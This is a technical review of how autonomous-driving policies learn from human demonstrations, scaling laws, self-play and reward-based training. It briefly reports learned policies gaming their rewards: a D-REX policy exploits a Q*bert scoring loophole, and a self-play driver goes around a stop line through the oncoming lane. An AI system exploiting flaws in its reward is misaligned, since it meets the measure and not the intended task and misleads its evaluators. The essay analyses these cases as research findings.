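D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, all except Pong. Its result in the game Q\*bert is doubtful as a success at imitation, because the policy scored 22,544, against 850 for the best demonstration, by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

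Brown and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. The gap between the best possible policy and the demonstrator must exceed the combined error from learning an inaccurate reward and from reinforcement learning failing to find the best policy. A better expert leaves a smaller gap, so the learned reward has to be more accurate. An error of up to ε in the reward at each step contributes 2ε/(1 − γ) to the combined error, where γ is the factor by which each later step counts less. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 2 points, on a scale where a policy earning one point at every step would total 100. If the best possible score is 95, the guarantee covers a demonstrator scoring 90, provided the search for a policy is accurate enough. It doesn't cover one scoring 94, though a policy might still beat that demonstrator.

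These methods also need a great deal of practice. Reinforcement learning took a million steps for each robot task and 50 million frames for each Atari game. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports results above the expert's on similar tasks from fewer demonstrations, and describes exploring the environment as essential for surpassing the expert. In driving, exploring means trying actions that no driver demonstrated.

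### The bound that survives

Kieto argues that the range of situations in the demonstrations is the fundamental limit on behavior cloning, whatever the expert's skill. Within that range, a policy trained only on one expert's recorded actions can outperform the expert by leaving out random errors, or by applying the same steering rule with better sensors or steadier control. It has no systematic way to correct errors the expert makes every time, because nothing in the recordings marks them as errors.

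## What more demonstrations and better ones buy

A developer who wants a better imitator can record more driving, more varied driving or better driving. These changes affect the data's quantity, measured in hours or frames; its coverage, the range of situations for which it contains an expert action; and its quality, how close the recorded actions come to what a good driver would do. A thousand hours on one straight highway cover few situations, while an afternoon of varied junctions is still poor data if the driver cuts every corner. To find out which of the three limits a system, a developer has to change one and hold the other two steady.

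### The driver's lapses in ALVINN's memory

Pomerleau's earlier rule for updating ALVINN's 200 stored patterns mostly discarded those with the lowest error, which the network had already learned. But a pattern can have a high error because it shows something uncommon, such as a sharp bend, or because the driver briefly steered badly. The network eventually learns the bend, and the rule discards that pattern once its error falls. The rule keeps the example of bad steering, because the network can't learn it while the other patterns contradict it.

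Pomerleau limited the damage from steering lapses, but did not eliminate it, by discarding five of the 200 patterns at random in each cycle. Any given pattern therefore had a 2.5 percent chance of being removed per cycle. A lapse that the network never fit would stay for about 40 cycles on average, three times as long as a typical pattern, and a training run had only about 50. A lapse from the first cycle had about a 28 percent chance of remaining at the end. Each lapse also entered as 15 patterns, because the 14 shifted copies took their labels from the same bad steering.

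Pomerleau's later rule for replacing stored training patterns balances left and right turns and doesn't use the network's error. A driver's mistake therefore no longer stays in storage longer because the network can't learn it. A sudden swerve to the left also shifts the average steering direction to the left, which makes left-turn patterns, including the swerve, more likely to be replaced. The rule still can't distinguish mistakes from good driving, and it works only if good patterns far outnumber bad ones.

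### Good and bad drivers in one data set

Most of a dataset can be good driving even when most of its examples of a particular situation are bad driving. Suppose ten people record equal hours on a highway. Nine keep two seconds behind the car ahead and drop back whenever they come closer, so they spend only 0.1 percent of their time at a gap of 0.8 seconds. The tenth spends 80 percent of the time at that gap. About 99 percent of the frames at 0.8 seconds then come from the tailgater, who is holding a steady speed. A network trained on these recordings learns to stay at that gap once it drifts that close, although nine-tenths of its data came from careful drivers.

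Some methods give doubtful demonstrations less weight. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) describes one that trains in rounds and weights each recorded action by a prediction from the previous round. Suppose the weight is the probability the previous policy gave that action, and that 60 percent of drivers stop fully at a stop sign while 40 percent roll through. Plain cloning gives a full stop a probability of 60 percent. The next round raises it to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent, the one after that to 77 percent, and further rounds bring it close to 100 percent. If most drivers rolled through, the same procedure would teach the network to roll through almost every time.

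Chen, Yong and Sun try to repair bad data. Their program measures how isolated each recorded state and action is from its nearest neighbors, labels the more isolated half as noisy, and trains a model on the other half to correct it. This beat existing methods on all their robot tasks, which included arm and hand manipulation and locomotion. But their noise consisted of random errors in individual states and actions, and poor drivers don't differ from good ones in that way. A tailgater's frames form a dense cluster, so the program would probably keep them. A correct emergency stop is isolated, so the program might label it as noisy. The researchers had the same worry about a robot's grasp, a rare moment on which the whole task depends, and designed their measure of isolation to protect such moments.

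Driving experiments provide less direct evidence on weighting or filtering demonstrations. DAVE's network matched its driver more often after training on recordings by a more practiced driver, and changing the expert program doubled students' success rate on Bench2Drive. Both comparisons replaced one set of demonstrations with another. A test of weighting or filtering would mix the two sets and check whether the policy drives as well as one trained on the better set alone.

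### How fast error falls with more data

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's error from the amount of data or computation in its training. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, worked with about 30,000 hours of real driving, divided into 4 million demonstrations of roughly 27 seconds each. They trained a planner that uses cameras and a laser scanner on sets ranging from 10,000 demonstrations to all 4 million. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths followed a power law:

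$$Y=0.683\,X^{-0.188}$$

Here X is the amount of training data and Y is the normalized error. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by about 12 percent, since 2^(−0.188) is about 0.88. Halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

A power law without a floor implies that the error would approach zero with unlimited data. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a floor. The group, which includes Bojarski and Muller of the PilotNet team, trained a small camera network on sets that doubled from 16 to 8,192 hours. They measured how far the end of a three-second planned path was from the recorded one:

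$$y=0.543+1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

In this formula x is the number of hours, and y is the error relative to that of the network trained on 16 hours. At 8,192 hours y is about 0.581, so unlimited data would reduce the remaining error by less than 7 percent. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3 percent improvement 29,000 and a 5 percent improvement 273,000. These figures may be too low, because when they fitted the formula only to sets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that actually took 8,192.

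The lowest error a network can reach depends on its size as well as the data. With about 3,000 hours of data, a network with 31.5 million weights matched the best error of one with 18.4 million. In this range, the smaller network was limited more by its size than by the amount of data.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, had far more data, 447,000 hours from the robotaxi company Waymo. Their networks receive the positions of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights from Waymo's perception system, rather than camera images. The researchers trained 84 networks of up to 118 million weights to predict how road users would move, and the loss fell as a power law of the computation used in training, plus a constant. Their exponents imply that the best use of ten times the computation is a network about 4.3 times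 as large, trained on 2.7 times as much data. At equal computation, the best network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suspect that driving networks need more data relative to their size than language models do because uncommon kinds of driving take so many examples to capture.

NVIDIA researchers ran a smaller test for *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model that writes out a short reason before it plans a path. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments lowered the error by 13 percent, but increasing it to 2 million lowered the error by less than 1 percent more. The researchers kept the number of training steps fixed, so the network was trained on each segment fewer times in the larger sets, which may have hidden some of the benefit of more data.

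### Whether the driving improves too

These formulas describe open-loop error. The closed-loop results differ much more:

| Study | Training data | Open-loop error | Closed-loop driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Up to 30,000 hours | Fell about 12% per doubling | Navigation and efficiency rose steadily, while safety and comfort slowed |
| Naumann and colleagues | Up to 8,192 hours | Fell toward a floor | No improvement beyond 256 hours |
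| Baniodeh and colleagues | Up to 447,000 hours | Fell with more computation | Failures also fell with more computation |

Zheng and colleagues tested their networks in closed-loop driving in 100 reconstructed street scenes, scoring them on safety, comfort, rule-following, efficiency and navigation. Gains in safety and comfort began to slow between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, or roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours. Rule-following improved unevenly, which they attribute partly to causal confusion. They caution that the scenes differed from those in their open-loop test, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

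Naumann and colleagues tested only highway lane keeping in light traffic, but even there the distance between road departures leveled off at about one kilometer. Their formula implies that open-loop error fell another 16 percent between 256 and 8,192 hours of training data, yet the driving did not improve. Making the training images look more like the simulator did not help, and neither did a larger planning component. The researchers partly blame covariate shift and suggest adding recovery examples. If they are right, the networks needed examples of a wider range of situations rather than more hours of similar driving.

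Waymo's networks drove better with scale. Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained each one to plan for a single car along a route, then ran it in 30-second simulated scenes. Because they changed only the scale and kept one simple design, the comparison is cleaner than those between unrelated planners. Their definition of failure also makes agreement with the open-loop results more likely. A scene counts as a failure if the car causes a collision or makes significantly more or less progress than the human driver did, so a network that copies the human's speed more closely will fail less often even if it is no safer. The input also makes agreement more likely, because positions and road shapes do not look different in a simulator the way camera images do.

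More data can also make driving worse. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* compared networks trained on 10 and 100 hours from the same CARLA town:

| Test | Trips completed, 10 hours | Trips completed, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather, regular traffic | 83% | 87% |
| New town, familiar weather, no traffic | 66% | 72% |
| New town and weather, no traffic | 91% | 55% |
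| New town and weather, regular traffic | 57% | 43% |
| New town and weather, dense traffic | 25% | 13% |

The extra 90 hours of driving data helped a little in the training town but hurt performance badly when both the town and the weather were new. On the empty streets of the third test, the network trained on 100 hours ran out of time on 42 percent of trips, compared with 4 percent for the network trained on 10 hours. This fits the shortcut of staying stopped after a stop. The training town had only 2.9 kilometers of road, so at an average of 15 kilometers per hour, 10 hours cover the whole town about 50 times and 100 hours about 500 times. The larger set mostly repeated streets the network had already seen, whereas Naumann and colleagues kept adding new places from more than ten countries.

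### A hundred examples of a rare event

Suppose an event happens once in 10,000 hours of driving, such as a mattress falling off the truck ahead. Recording 100 examples takes a million hours on average. Because the events come at random, exactly a million hours would yield at least 100 of them only about half the time, and a 95 percent chance takes about 1.17 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving eight hours a day would need four years. For the same event, existing data sets would contain:

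| Recordings | Hours | Expected examples | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 72 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 | 0.8 | 56% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 | 45 | Nearly 100% |

The table's figures apply to a random sample of driving hours. Developers who instead search a larger archive for the events need to keep very little of it, since 100 clips of 20 seconds last only 33 minutes, but those clips are hard to find. A million hours contain 180 million 20-second clips, so a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary clip in 10,000 would return 18,000 false alarms along with the 100 real events.

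Rare examples, once found, are far more useful than ordinary ones. Zheng and colleagues picked two scene types, out of 23, on which the planner did badly and increased the number of examples of each while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations.

| Scene | Examples | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change near a side road | 4,972 → 7,218 → 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.711 → 0.529 |
| Joining a highway's main road | 643 → 1,485 → 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.653 → 0.593 |

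In the lane-change scenes, about 17,000 extra demonstrations, or some 125 hours, cut the error by a third. If the overall power law held for these scenes, the same reduction from general driving would take about eight times the data, or more than 100,000 additional hours. The comparison is rough because the law describes average error and these scenes were unusually hard for the planner. The gains were also measured open-loop.

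A network does not need examples of every combination of circumstances. Zheng and colleagues left two kinds of scene out of training, including one in which the car moves over for an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 demonstrations, the planner did worse in both than in similar scenes from its training data. With 2 million, it did better in the highway scene than in some scenes it had trained on, apparently by combining fast driving with the slow swerves it had learned elsewhere. More demonstrations of varied driving can therefore fill some gaps in coverage if they contain the parts of the missing scene, but they help less with an event that has no familiar parts.

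### Which hours developers keep

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries, less a portion held out for testing. KE:SAI describes these hours as curated and guesses that NVIDIA selected them from more than a million. If the guess is right, NVIDIA kept at most about one hour in twelve, and an event that occurs once in 10,000 hours would appear about 100 times in a million hours of the original data.

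For a smaller set of 700,000 video segments with written reasons, the NVIDIA researchers use rules to pick out clips in which the driver makes a clear decision. Eleven kinds of decision are reactions, such as yielding to a pedestrian or braking for a car that cuts in, and five involve preparation, such as waiting for a gap before a lane change. The researchers balance the number of clips across these kinds. For a reaction, they usually train on the moment half a second before the driver responds, so that the cause is already visible. DAVE-2's team had selected data in a similar but cruder way when it raised the share of curves in its training data.

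Careful training can make up for a large difference in hours of data, at least on a benchmark. KE:SAI's open recipe uses about 1,800 hours of public data, of which 1,650 come from the Physical AI AV data set, 124 from nuPlan and 7 from AlpaSim's training scenes. Training takes less than a day on one machine with eight GPUs. The 68-million-parameter policy beat both Alpamayo-R1 (which KE:SAI calls Alpamayo 1) and Alpamayo 1.5 on AlpaSim, with about one forty-fourth of Alpamayo's hours. However, some of its training data came from the same simulator, and short scenes are a poor test of how a policy handles events that happen once in 10,000 hours. The result is good evidence that, for ordinary driving, the hours beyond 1,800 matter less than how a policy learns from its data.

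### Who counts as a good driver

Developers say less about how they choose drivers than about how they choose scenes. NVIDIA asked DAVE-2's drivers to do little more than pay attention. For Alpamayo-R1, human annotators remove clips with illegal or unsafe driving before they write reasons for the driving. NVIDIA describes this step for the human-labeled clips, which are about a tenth of the clips with written reasons. The filter removes a clip of a driver running a red light, but not clips of a driver who always brakes a little late.

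Baniodeh and colleagues used only recordings of Waymo's safety drivers, the trained people who sit behind the wheel of its test cars, and excluded any miles that the car drove itself, even in part. They call this choice "a quality measure". It selects a type of driver but does not rank drivers within that type.

Their networks nevertheless learned from many other people. In the main stage of training, each network predicts the movements of eight road users per scene, who can include ordinary motorists, cyclists and pedestrians whom Waymo did not choose. Only the short final stage, with at most a thousandth of the computation, trains the network to plan solely for Waymo's own car, using the selected drivers' demonstrations.

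## Learning to drive better than the demonstrator

An imitator needs information from outside the recordings to correct errors that all its demonstrators make. Engineers can provide it by writing a reward that scores the driving, letting the policy learn from the consequences of its own mistakes in a simulator, or replacing the human demonstrator with a program that drives better.

### Adding a reward to imitation

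At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and on a simple reward at the same time. The policy π maximizes the sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the total reward R that the policy earns when it drives in a simulator, discounted by a factor of γ per step. The second is behavior cloning with the log loss on the recordings D, weighted by λ. The reward is zero unless the car comes within a meter of another vehicle or the road's edge, and then it falls by the shortfall in meters. For example, a car that passes 0.4 meters from a parked van has a reward of −0.6. The reward doesn't cover lane keeping, traffic rules or manners, so the policy has to learn them from the recordings.

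Combining imitation with a reward can correct a habit that every driver shares. Suppose all the drivers pass parked cars with a gap of 0.6 meters, and the imitation penalty for a gap of g meters is 12.5λ(g − 0.6)². If the reward is g − 1, the best gap is 0.6 + 0.04/λ. The policy leaves 0.64 meters with λ = 1 and 1 meter with λ = 0.1. Cloning alone would leave 0.6 meters.

The researchers trained a classifier to find hard test scenes by estimating how likely an existing Waymo planner was to crash or nearly crash in each ten-second recording. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the car collided or left the road. The researchers trained all four policies on the hardest tenth of the data.

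| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Distance covered, relative to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in the simulator and learns to reach the same states as the recorded driver. On the hardest scenes, adding the reward reduced failures by 38 percent compared with closed-loop imitation and by 55 percent compared with plain cloning. Over all scenes, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than the method with the reward, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. The reward therefore helped most where human examples were scarce. The "all scenes" column comes from a different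 set of recordings, which may be why its failure rates are higher than those for the hardest half.

The combined policy was safer partly because it covered less ground. A small extra reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety. The researchers examined 40 failures each for the combined policy and closed-loop imitation. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's, a car replaying its recorded movements hit the policy's car after the policy had left the human driver's path. The recorded drivers presumably had almost no collisions in these scenes, so the experiment is evidence that adding a reward improves an imitator, but not that the resulting policy drives better than people.

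### Self-play without demonstrations

In self-play, one policy controls every road user in a simulator and learns from what happens to all of them. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained such a policy at Apple without human driving data, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW. GIGAFLOW draws no images. Each car receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, with some noise, but not where the others are going.

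A car earns reward for reaching its goal and staying centered in its lane, and loses reward for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and abrupt movements. The simulator weights these terms differently for each car, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run traffic lights, and a few drive against the flow of traffic. Each car is given only its own weights, so it has to learn to cope with other cars without being told their intentions.

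A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometers in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. That is about 9,500 years of driving, compared with about 51 years (447,000 hours) in Waymo's recordings. At less than $5 per million kilometers, the run cost under $8,000. The researchers tracked the cars' progress on a highway where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, some merged successfully, and after 100 billion every car got through.

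In *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (December 3, 2026), Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open version of GIGAFLOW that trains about as fast on one current GPU as the original did on eight older ones. Its policy has 3.8 million weights and no memory. The table compares both systems with other planners that receive exact positions. The nuPlan benchmark starts 15-second drives from real recordings and scores progress, safety, comfort and compliance from 0 to 100. The surrounding cars either respond to the policy using a simple car-following formula or repeat their recorded movements.

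| Planner | Method | nuPlan, responsive traffic | nuPlan, replayed traffic | Longest6 | Longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | 93.8 | none | 92 | none |
| OpenGigaflow | Self-play | 91.8 | 87.5 | 90 | 61 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.1 | 92.8 | none | none |
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | none | none | none | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.7 | 89.6 | none | none |
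| PlanT | Imitation | none | none | 81 | 62 |

With responsive traffic, self-play beats the imitation planner by 9 to 11 points. With replayed traffic, the imitation planner is ahead of OpenGigaflow. On Longest6 v2, OpenGigaflow scores about the same as the imitator PlanT and the student of Nguyen and colleagues, which drives from sensor input, but 12 points below the rule-based PDM-Lite. The comparison is somewhat unfair to self-play, because its policies were not tuned for these benchmarks, while each of the other planners was designed or trained for the benchmark it was tested on.

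In self-play traffic, GIGAFLOW averaged over 3 million kilometers between incidents and OpenGigaflow about 680,000. Charraut and colleagues warn that their OpenGigaflow figure comes from familiar maps and traffic controlled by the same policy, so it is weak evidence of how the policy would perform among other drivers.

### Further training after imitation

Guan and colleagues find that reinforcement learning is less common than imitation in end-to-end driving, and most useful as a complement to it. In one widely used approach, a policy first learns from recordings and then trains in a simulator. *Apollo World* (2026) describes a version in which the reward penalizes collisions, small gaps and slow progress. The policy also continues to train on the recorded actions, with a weight of 0.5, and is penalized for moving far from the initial policy. These two terms keep it from abandoning ordinary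 driving to gain reward. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that the earlier policies it compared succeeded on none of the Longest6 v2 routes, even after large-scale imitation, and that reinforcement learning improved every metric.

Gao and colleagues give the most detailed account of what closed-loop training adds. They trained openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, further on recordings and then in closed loop on AlpaSim. Compared with training on recordings alone, closed-loop training raised the average score by 0.30 in left turns and 0.38 in right turns, on a scale from 0 to 1. In turns, the car left its route in 3 scenes, down from 21, and left the road in 6, down from 14.

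Training for longer on recordings gave the lowest open-loop error of any version in its group, but it also added 18 scenes with an at-fault failure, more than any other change the researchers tried. This is partly because a recording is a poor guide once the policy has strayed from it, since it describes a different position at a different moment in the traffic. In such states, the researchers ended up using the recording only for the driver's position in the lane.

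Starting from an imitator may also limit how much the policy can improve. In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning after imitation often levels off because the result still depends on the original policy, and that it can make the policy drift. They train two branches in parallel, one on imitation and one on reward, and report that the combination can correct poor choices by the human drivers.

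### DriveZero: replacing the human teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of steps, and Da Col and colleagues point out that a camera-based policy needs newly rendered images at every one. *DriveZero* (2026), from the car maker Xiaomi's driving team, avoids this by splitting the work between a privileged teacher that needs no images and a student that uses only cameras.

The teacher, DriveRL, is a network with 5.7 million weights that receives the exact scene. It trained from scratch in simulated worlds that began from 922,703 recorded scenes, in about 21 hours on 96 GPUs. The recordings supplied the starting positions, the movements of some road users and the goals, but the teacher never trained on the human driver's actions. Its reward at each step is:

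$$r=h+(1-d)\Big(g+\frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_k\Big)$$

Here h is a penalty for a collision or for leaving the road, d is 1 if such an event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and g is a single bonus of 0.5 for reaching the goal. The six scores q_k, each between 0 and 1, cover lane crossing, centering, distance to the curb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Since the formula multiplies them, a car with 0.9 on all six gets 53 percent of the full amount, and a car with a zero on any one gets none of it, however high its other scores are.

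On nuPlan's main set of scenes, the teacher scored 95.2 with replayed traffic, compared with 93.5 for the human drivers' recorded paths. With responsive traffic the gap was much wider, 94.3 to 80.3, but that comparison is unfair to the humans because a recorded path cannot adjust when the surrounding cars behave differently than they did in the original drive.

The team placed the teacher in recorded scenes, let it drive on for four seconds, and trained the student to match its path. The student proposes 64 paths from four camera images. Training corrects only the proposal closest to the teacher's path, so the others can represent different options. A separate part of the network learns to predict each proposal's NAVSIM score, and the student follows the proposal with the highest predicted score.

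The table gives results on the first version of NAVSIM, whose four-second plans and scoring formula appeared earlier.

| Driver | Score | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Safe time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveRL (teacher, exact scene) | 95.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 91.5 |
| Human drivers | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| DriveZero (student, cameras) | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 |
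| DriveZero with 237,000 simulated scenes | 95.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 |

With the simulated scenes, the student scored 95.3, which is higher than the human drivers and half a point below the teacher. The teacher was its demonstrator, and the humans were not. The student's lead over the humans comes entirely from progress. Its five extra points of progress add about 2.1 points to the overall score, while its lower safety scores subtract roughly 1.6. The student caused a collision in at least 0.8 percent of scenes. The humans caused none, partly because of how the benchmark selects its scenes. Even so, a higher score that reflects faster driving and more collisions is a poor reason to call the student the better driver.

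A better demonstrator alone did not improve the student. In a test with a smaller network, the student scored 93.9 when trained on the human paths and 93.6 when trained on the teacher's. It reached 94.4 only when the teacher also drove toward other destinations from the same scenes, which gave the student several correct paths for one set of images. Human recordings cannot provide these extra paths, but a privileged teacher can, as in "Learning by Cheating".

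On the harder second version of NAVSIM, the student with simulated scenes also outscored its teacher, 57.1 to 55.6, even though the teacher had exact information. The teacher lost many points on comfort. The student's scoring part had trained on NAVSIM's rules, so it could rank smoother paths above the ones the teacher would have driven. The demonstrations did not contain this information, which probably explains much of the student's lead.

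### Training toward the score

An obvious objection to DriveZero's success on NAVSIM is that the network was trained on the rules later used to score it, while the people in the recordings weren't trying to score well on them. Hand-written rules also leave things out. Neither DriveRL's reward nor the nuPlan score counts red-light violations. In a separate experiment, the Xiaomi team added a penalty for running red lights, and violations fell from 3.9 to 2.0 percent. All six of the policy's nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so choosing between the two policies by score would favor the one that runs more red lights.

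The best reply is that these policies also do well on tests whose rules they did not train on. DriveZero, with the simulated scenes, averaged 46.6 on the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM without tuning for it. A version of DrivoR that learned from human paths and the same kind of simulated data scored 38.1. GIGAFLOW's single policy did well on tests whose rules conflict. For example, CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it at all. These results make it unlikely that the gains come only from fitting one formula. They don't resolve the broader worry, because all these tests are simulations with hand-written rules.

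### Simple traffic and simple physics

Simulated road users are much more predictable than real ones. In DriveRL's training simulations, most other cars either replayed recordings or used a car-following formula, and all pedestrians replayed recordings. Self-play makes traffic more varied, but *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that maximize reward may diverge from human behavior and fail to coordinate safely with people. Cars that all run the same network could settle on a way of taking turns at a junction that no human driver would expect.

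A small amount of human driving data may improve policies trained by self-play. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained by self-play on 100 maps scored 0.60 on one test and caused a collision in 30 percent of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human demonstrations to keep the policies close to human habits raised the score to 0.72 and cut collisions to 18 percent of scenes. Three hours of demonstrations helped less than 30 minutes did. Policies trained on 10,000 maps without any human driving scored 0.89, so the variety of roads mattered more in this study than the human demonstrations. That result is relevant to a criticism in *TerraZero* (2026) that GIGAFLOW trained on variants of a few synthetic maps.

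The Xiaomi team also tried self-play, with the policy controlling up to ten other cars. The average nuPlan score rose only from 93.0 to 93.1, which the team attributes to the benchmark's traffic being too simple to reward better interaction. They used the self-play version on real cars, where it drove a small fleet on a crowded city road using the cars' own perception. This was the teacher, not the camera-only student, and the team published a video but no figure for the distance between takeovers.

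A simulator's physics can also be too simple. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their early policies took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, until the researchers limited the tires' grip. The policies also made no real progress in CARLA until training varied how strongly the car responded to steering and throttle.

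### When the reward is wrong

Sisask and colleagues also describe a faulty reward. Their simulator penalized a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This explained about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike their simulator, also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light changes. The policy often ignored stop signs too, because the reward did not cover them. On Longest6, their better policy scored 23, compared with 92 for GIGAFLOW, though it had trained on only 57 years of driving and had about a tenth as many weights.

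A few hand-written rules cannot cover every encounter. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) compares ways of improving an imitation-based policy after release, using moments when people took over driving. Optimizing hand-written objectives worked slightly better than the paper's method when the car met predictable oncoming traffic, but gained little elsewhere. Across five kinds of difficult scene, the released policy succeeded 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent after direct imitation of the takeovers and 81.6 percent with the paper's method. In one scene, the released policy braked at 2.5 meters per second squared and hit a pedestrian, while the improved policy braked earlier and at 3.8. At those rates, a car traveling at 10 meters per second would stop in 20 meters and about 13 meters, respectively.

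A reward can mislead a policy, as a demonstrator can, but a fault in a reward is easier to find and repair. Sisask and colleagues found theirs by watching recordings of the failures, and could remove it by lengthening a line on the map. A habit of braking late, spread over thousands of hours of recorded driving, cannot be corrected in one place. But someone has to notice the fault in the reward, and a benchmark that ignores red lights will not reveal a fault in how the policy handles them. This favors the design of Lu and colleagues, in which the reward covers a few clear dangers and imitation supplies everything that is hard to write down.

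### Recorded driving or closed-loop feedback

Few developers rely on only one source of training data, but they disagree about which should be the core. The case for human data is that it supplies what no one knows how to simulate or specify, including real camera images, the driving customs of a particular city, and the range of strange events on roads. Even DriveZero, which never copied a human path, needed nearly a million recorded scenes as starting points for its simulated worlds. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on 80,000 hours of human driving, and its page about AlpaSim presents closed-loop simulation as a requirement for testing policies. Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a few large models trained on vast datasets work better than many specialized ones, because the models learn from the data what is relevant instead of relying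 on "brittle human priors."

Proponents of closed-loop feedback argue that recordings cover too few situations. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls behavior cloning the dominant method and attributes its brittleness to this limited coverage. Waymo also considers replaying recordings insufficient, because the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions." It uses simulated traffic that responds to the car, both to test its system on rare events and to make reinforcement learning possible. A separate model, the Waymo Critic, checks millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles for bad driving, so that the driving system does not evaluate itself.

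Similarly, the truck developer Plus (2026) uses self-play to rehearse rare negotiations with other drivers millions of times, but anchors the training in real driving. Neither company relies on the learned policy alone. Plus checks several candidate paths for collisions before the truck follows one, and an independent safety system in Waymo's cars checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

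Waymo's 200 million miles without a driver are far stronger evidence of good driving than any benchmark score in this debate. But they cannot show which kind of training matters more, because Waymo's cars combine human recordings, simulation, reinforcement learning, detailed maps, three kinds of sensor and the independent safety check.
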